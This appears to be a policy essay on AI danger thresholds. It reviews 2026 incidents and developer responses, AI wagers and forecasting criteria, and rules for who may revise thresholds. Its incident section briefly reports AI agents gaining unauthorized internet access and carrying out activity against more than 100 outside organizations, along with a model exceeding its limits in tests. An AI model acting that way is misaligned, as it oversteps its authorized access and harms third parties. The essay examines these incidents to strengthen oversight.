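| Critical in cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | OpenAI | Yes | Some work paused; extra monitoring; restricted release |
| Declarations of AGI, September 2026 | Brockman and Huang | No | None |
| Unauthorized internet access, September 2026 | No written threshold | Yes | 11-day training pause |
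| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its limits in tests, September 2026 | OpenAI, by its own safety criteria | Yes | Release dropped; GPT-6.2 Astra released in November |
| AI speeds up AI research, September to November 2026 | Anthropic, for its written threshold | Yes | 14-day wait before using new models; calls for legislation |

The declarations of AGI had the least effect. OpenAI's Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era with Astra two days after the company had placed the model at its highest level of danger in cybersecurity. OpenAI restricted Astra because of the harm it could do to other people's computers. The company announced no further measures in response to the possibility that Astra was AGI.

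Incidents caused alarm more reliably than written thresholds did. An intrusion has a victim, and nobody can object that the test was too easy. Three of the written thresholds led to safeguards with little or no alarm, as thresholds should if the safeguards are good enough. The self-replication paper involved no outside victim, no response had been agreed in advance, and nothing came of it.

Astra's Critical finding is the clearest evidence against the argument that people always revise a proxy when a system meets it. OpenAI had published its definition of "Critical" in April 2025, 16 months before it first suspected that Astra met it. It applied the label to its own flagship model shortly before launch, to its own disadvantage, when it could have said that the tests were unrealistic or that "Critical" had always meant something worse. This case refutes the claim that crossing a threshold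 never causes alarm. It doesn't show that OpenAI will apply the next definition as strictly, and the company was already rewriting its framework.

### Whether the alarm lasted

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 14 and 11 days. The company had said it would resume once it had better safeguards, and it made repairs before resuming, so the short pauses don't necessarily indicate fading concern. It also said in September that it expected to need more pauses.

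Scott Alexander's prediction that escaping AIs would become one more job for the cybersecurity department was partly right. Most of the companies' work after the incidents was security work, and Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. In October, OpenAI said it had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, but it announced no new pause, although a single intrusion had led to one in July. People may have been getting used to such incidents, but OpenAI had found the cases it reported in October by reviewing past activity, and it had tightened its security since July.

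The leaders' general concern about the pace of AI lasted, and by late November they were asking for binding rules. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarizes Axios interviews with more than two dozen people who knew of internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some employees said unreleased models had become harder to control and some next-generation models might never be released to the public. The companies were debating whether to keep such models in the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones. Neither had announced a general halt, and both continued to release products.

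Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the best of Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he does not accept that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. Someone who agrees with him would see the pauses as a response to the wrong problem, since better security around a training run does little to show that the resulting model will be safe.

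Most of this record comes from the companies. Tech Trenches observes that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's delay of its next training run, because they never saw the original date and will not see the real one. Tech Trenches still believes that some delay occurred, because a false statement in a stock market filing has legal consequences. The companies can also gain from looking cautious. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

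The ten cases are also not independent. Two companies made nearly all the decisions, and six of the cases fell within five months, when each event made people more alert to the next. A similar threshold finding might draw much less attention in a calmer period.

The record also leaves out the crossings that matter most to the argument. If a developer discovers that a model has passed a threshold, redefines the threshold and says nothing, outsiders have no announcement or pause to study. They can study only the cases that somebody disclosed, which makes alarm look more common than it is.

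## Ways to keep a threshold from receding

A developer can quietly redefine a threshold only if nobody else has the original wording or a say in changing it. People who bet on AI face the same problem on a smaller scale, because whoever is losing has a reason to reinterpret the terms, so several have published their terms in advance.

### Wagers with written terms

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Turing had not said how long the questioning should last or how skilled the judges should be, so the two men had to settle such details. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each (Kurzweil, 2002, *A wager on the Turing test*). The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how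 human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the people.

Kurzweil and Kapor can change these rules only by agreement, and only if a rule turns out to be inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent. "Unfair" is vague enough that a bettor about to lose could call almost any test unfair. But he would still have to persuade the other bettor or, if one of the two is unavailable, a committee that includes a member for each side.

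GPT-4.5's success in 2025 doesn't win the bet between Kapor and Kurzweil, because Jones and Bergen gave their judges five minutes and the bet requires two hours. The 2025 paper *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* similarly criticizes an earlier online game, whose two-minute chats it considers too short to expose weaknesses in long-term coherence or abstract reasoning. Kapor and Kurzweil had put the two-hour requirement in writing 23 years before GPT-4.5 passed. If Kapor had first asked for it afterward, he would have seemed to be moving the goalposts.

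Kurzweil also turned down an easy win in 2014, when people claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. He found it lacking and published a transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Neither man has publicly conceded. In a 2025 copy of the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), forecasters gave an AI an 85% chance of passing in time. The result may matter less by then, since CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes the test as a formal benchmark that was largely abandoned years ago.

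In *AI Bet!*, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labor economics midterm, he bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six latest midterms by 30 January 2029. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, who may throw an exam out.

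Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the midterm on which ChatGPT had got a D. An A started at 60. "Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He had first suspected that the training data included the answers on his blog, which would have been an independent reason to discount the result. A new exam could test that suspicion. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* opens with the Gospel story of doubting Thomas and reports that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90 on a new exam, where an A started at 50.

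Caplan still didn't concede, because he gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and the terms of the bet allow him to wait. A system with an 85% chance of an A on each exam would get at least five As out of six only 78% of the time. Barnett was not sure in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that GPT-4 was good enough. The choice of exam also matters a great deal. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports that the same model scored 4 out of 90 on questions from a course at the University of Rochester.

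Barnett has also lost a bet. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, he and Tamay Besiroglu bet in 2022 that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones before 2026. The milestones included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a robot that puts away the dishes, and 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Both men conceded in 2023. Barnett also decided that the milestones had been badly chosen, partly because random guessing scores 25% on MMLU. Because he accepted the loss anyway, nobody could suspect him of criticizing the milestones to save money.

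The list of ten tasks that Gary Marcus used against claims of AGI comes from his bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of that year. Four are things an ordinary adult might do, such as following the plot of a new film. Two require an expert, and four are at the limit of what anyone can do: Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays, Nobel-caliber discoveries, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Brundage needs at least two of those last four, even if AI can do the other six tasks. He is risking $20,000 to win $2,000, which makes sense as a gamble only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%, although both men are giving the money to charity.

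The two men agreed beforehand that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, which is unusual for a skeptic and an optimist. But "Pulitzer-caliber" is vague, and a panel with broad discretion will have to apply it. The two men have also amended the terms openly. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they limited it to proofs that use theorems already in computer-checked libraries and set the standard at 20 successes out of 20.

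Caplan has another bet, with Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, about AI's effects rather than its abilities. Karnofsky wins if, in any year up to 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Quadrupling in 20 years would take growth of about 7.2% a year. Caplan notes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that he himself judges whether either condition has plausibly been true. A developer can't train a model to do well on this test without changing the world economy, but that also means the test can't give an early warning.

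| Wager | Deadline | Stakes | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil and Kapor | End of 2029 | $20,000, to charity | Open |
| Caplan and Barnett | 30 January 2029 | $500 each | Open; Caplan expects to lose |
| Barnett and Besiroglu against two others | Start of 2026 or 2030 | Up to $1,000 from the pair | Both conceded in 2023 |
| Marcus and Brundage | End of 2027 | $2,000 against $20,000, to charity | Open |
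| Caplan and Karnofsky | End of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | Open |

None of these bettors has rewritten the terms to escape a loss, but they volunteered to have their errors recorded, and little money is at stake. A company would have far more reason to dispute a threshold that could delay a product worth billions.

### Forecasting questions with fixed criteria

Metaculus has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive, one for a "weakly general" system and another for a "general" one. Each requires a single system to meet four criteria.

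| Question | Criterion | Has a system met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | A Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, from a former chatbot contest | Disputed |
| Weakly general | 90% on a robust set of Winograd's pronoun puzzles | Very probably |
| Weakly general | A top-quarter score in SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | The score, yes; the limit on training, probably not |
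| Weakly general | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Not shown for a general system |
| General | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Not shown |
| General | Assembling a complicated model car from instructions | Not shown |
| General | At least 75% on every MMLU subject and 90% on average | Very probably |
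| General | 90% of interview-level programming problems right at the first attempt | Very probably |

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counts three of the four weaker criteria as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credits GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun puzzles and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. But the question requires a single system to meet all the criteria. The rules, which the software researcher Andy Matuschak quotes in his notes, exclude a bundle of specialized programs and call for a system that can explain its answers. It is also doubtful that the Turing test has been passed. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) describes it as the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which a judge tries to expose the program.

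The limit on SAT exams in training data shows how a criterion can stay the same but stop measuring what people care about. It was meant to prevent a program from passing by memorizing old exams. Developers now train language models on much of the public internet, which very probably contains more than ten SAT exams, and they rarely publish their training data. Read strictly, the rule could disqualify a model for having seen too many SAT exams, even if it can prove new theorems.

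In July 2026 Metaculus forecasters still expected the weaker question to resolve in August 2028 and the stronger one in October 2032. A company could bring the first date forward by training a model on Atari games, without making the model more useful or more dangerous. The criteria still include the pronoun puzzles, four years after the paper that declared them defeated.

Fixing the criteria doesn't settle what they stand for, either. Matuschak thinks one of these definitions describes a weak superintelligence rather than AGI, and a reader who sees only the headline date may have neither in mind.

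### If-then commitments

Bets and forecasts record who was right, but they don't require anyone to act when they resolve. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky proposed that developers commit in advance to taking certain measures if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. In his main example, the ability is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the measure is making sure that users can't easily get the model to do so. People who disagree about whether such a model will exist in two years or twenty can agree on this commitment today, and the developer doesn't have to take the precautions until they are needed.

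The developers' safety frameworks are the main attempt to put this idea into practice, but government planners can also use it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, suggests concrete triggers for rethinking plans that assume AGI is far away. One is AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks. Another is AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

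The 50% trigger needs a method of counting. The 26% that Anthropic reported for August 2026 may not be roughly halfway there, because it measures work that Claude "led", which may not be the same as work that Claude "substantially automated". Two honest people could disagree about whether the same laboratory had passed 50%. An if-then commitment should therefore name the method and the person who applies it as well as the number.

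The action a threshold calls for matters as much as the observation that triggers it. RAND's triggers call for planners to revise their assumptions, which they can do without changing any policy, so the triggers are of little use even if everyone can check whether they have been met.

### Who may change the rule

A developer that can edit its own commitment can escape it by changing either half. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, suggests asking of any definition of AGI who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who checks it from outside and who may revise it. A definition from an interested party is less suitable as a public standard, though it may still be right. The same questions apply to definitions of danger, and the company itself is the answer to most of them when the definition comes from its own safety framework.

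An outside judge can decide whether a threshold has been met, instead of the developer. Barnett can appeal to another economist, and Microsoft obtained an expert panel to check any declaration of AGI, though the companies later switched to fixed dates. Outside judging fails if the developer chooses the judges, keeps the criteria secret, controls what the judges can see, or can rewrite the rule before asking for a ruling.

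A notice period deals with that problem by delaying when changes take effect. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 comes close to requiring one. When a large developer makes a material change to its safety framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons, but it has until 30 days after the change to do so. A company could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later.

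If Anthropic had been required to give 60 days' notice before any change, its narrower security rule of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 13 July, 52 days after it released Claude Opus 4. The company would have had to meet the older standard or delay the release. A notice period works only if it is longer than the advance warning a developer has that its model will reach a threshold.

The European Union's AI Act takes the decision away from developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer may argue that its own model is an exception, but only the European Commission can change the threshold, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments normally have three months to object. The same procedure applies to raising and lowering the threshold, so the Commission can't lower it quickly if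 smaller models prove dangerous.

In the United States, the operator of a nuclear power plant needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval before making a change that would make its emergency plan less effective, but it can make other changes to the plan on its own. An AI developer could follow the same principle by tightening thresholds immediately and loosening them only after an outside review.

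The operator has to decide whether a change tightens or loosens the threshold, which is harder for AI thresholds because one revision can do both. Anthropic's revised threshold for new weapons, for example, is stricter in one way and looser in another. The safest rule is to treat every mixed change as a loosening, since a developer could otherwise use a small tightening to disguise a large loosening.

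### Revising a threshold after a model reaches it

A rule that nobody can change also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and they cite evidence that questions from widely used tests have leaked into training data. Developers can train for a fixed test, deliberately or not. A limit on computing power goes out of date as methods improve, because a later model can do the same damage with less. A badly chosen threshold also gives false alarms, as Anthropic came to believe its early rule on self-copying would.

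Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 80 of 100 hacking exercises. A new model solves 82. The developer then discovers that the answers to 30 of the exercises were on a public website before training began. The model solved all 30, but only 52 of the other 70, or 74%. If the developer drops those 30 exercises and keeps the 80% standard, the threshold becomes 56 of 70, which the model does not reach.

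The reason passes the test for a legitimate revision, because published answers would spoil an exercise even if no model had ever reached 80. But the staff examined only the exercises the model had solved. An outside reviewer also checks the 18 it failed and finds that in six of them the grading software rejected an attack that worked. The corrected score is 58 out of 70, or 83%, so the model is over the threshold after all.

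A procedure for such cases could run as follows:

1. The safeguards apply from the day the model reaches the threshold as written, whatever anyone thinks of the test.
2. The developer publishes the change it wants, its reasons, and how the change would affect the result for each of its existing models.
3. Reviewers whom the developer can't dismiss examine the whole test. They also run new exercises that the developer has never seen.
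4. If they accept the change, it takes effect 60 days after publication. The reviewers may shorten the wait, but the developer may not.
5. If anyone finds that the threshold is too lax, the developer can tighten it the same day.

If the reviewers had found no grading errors, the developer would have kept unnecessary safeguards in place for up to 60 days. That is a real disadvantage in a competitive market, and it comes from not letting the company decide alone. A halt to training would set the developer back much more than a filter or a limit on access, so a developer might reasonably want faster reviews for its most burdensome promises.

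The notice rule must also cover changes to itself. Otherwise a developer could abolish the 60-day notice period and then drop the threshold on the same day. Even then, a company that adopted the procedure voluntarily could abandon it and accept the damage to its reputation. To prevent that, a regulator or the other party to a contract must be able to enforce the rule.
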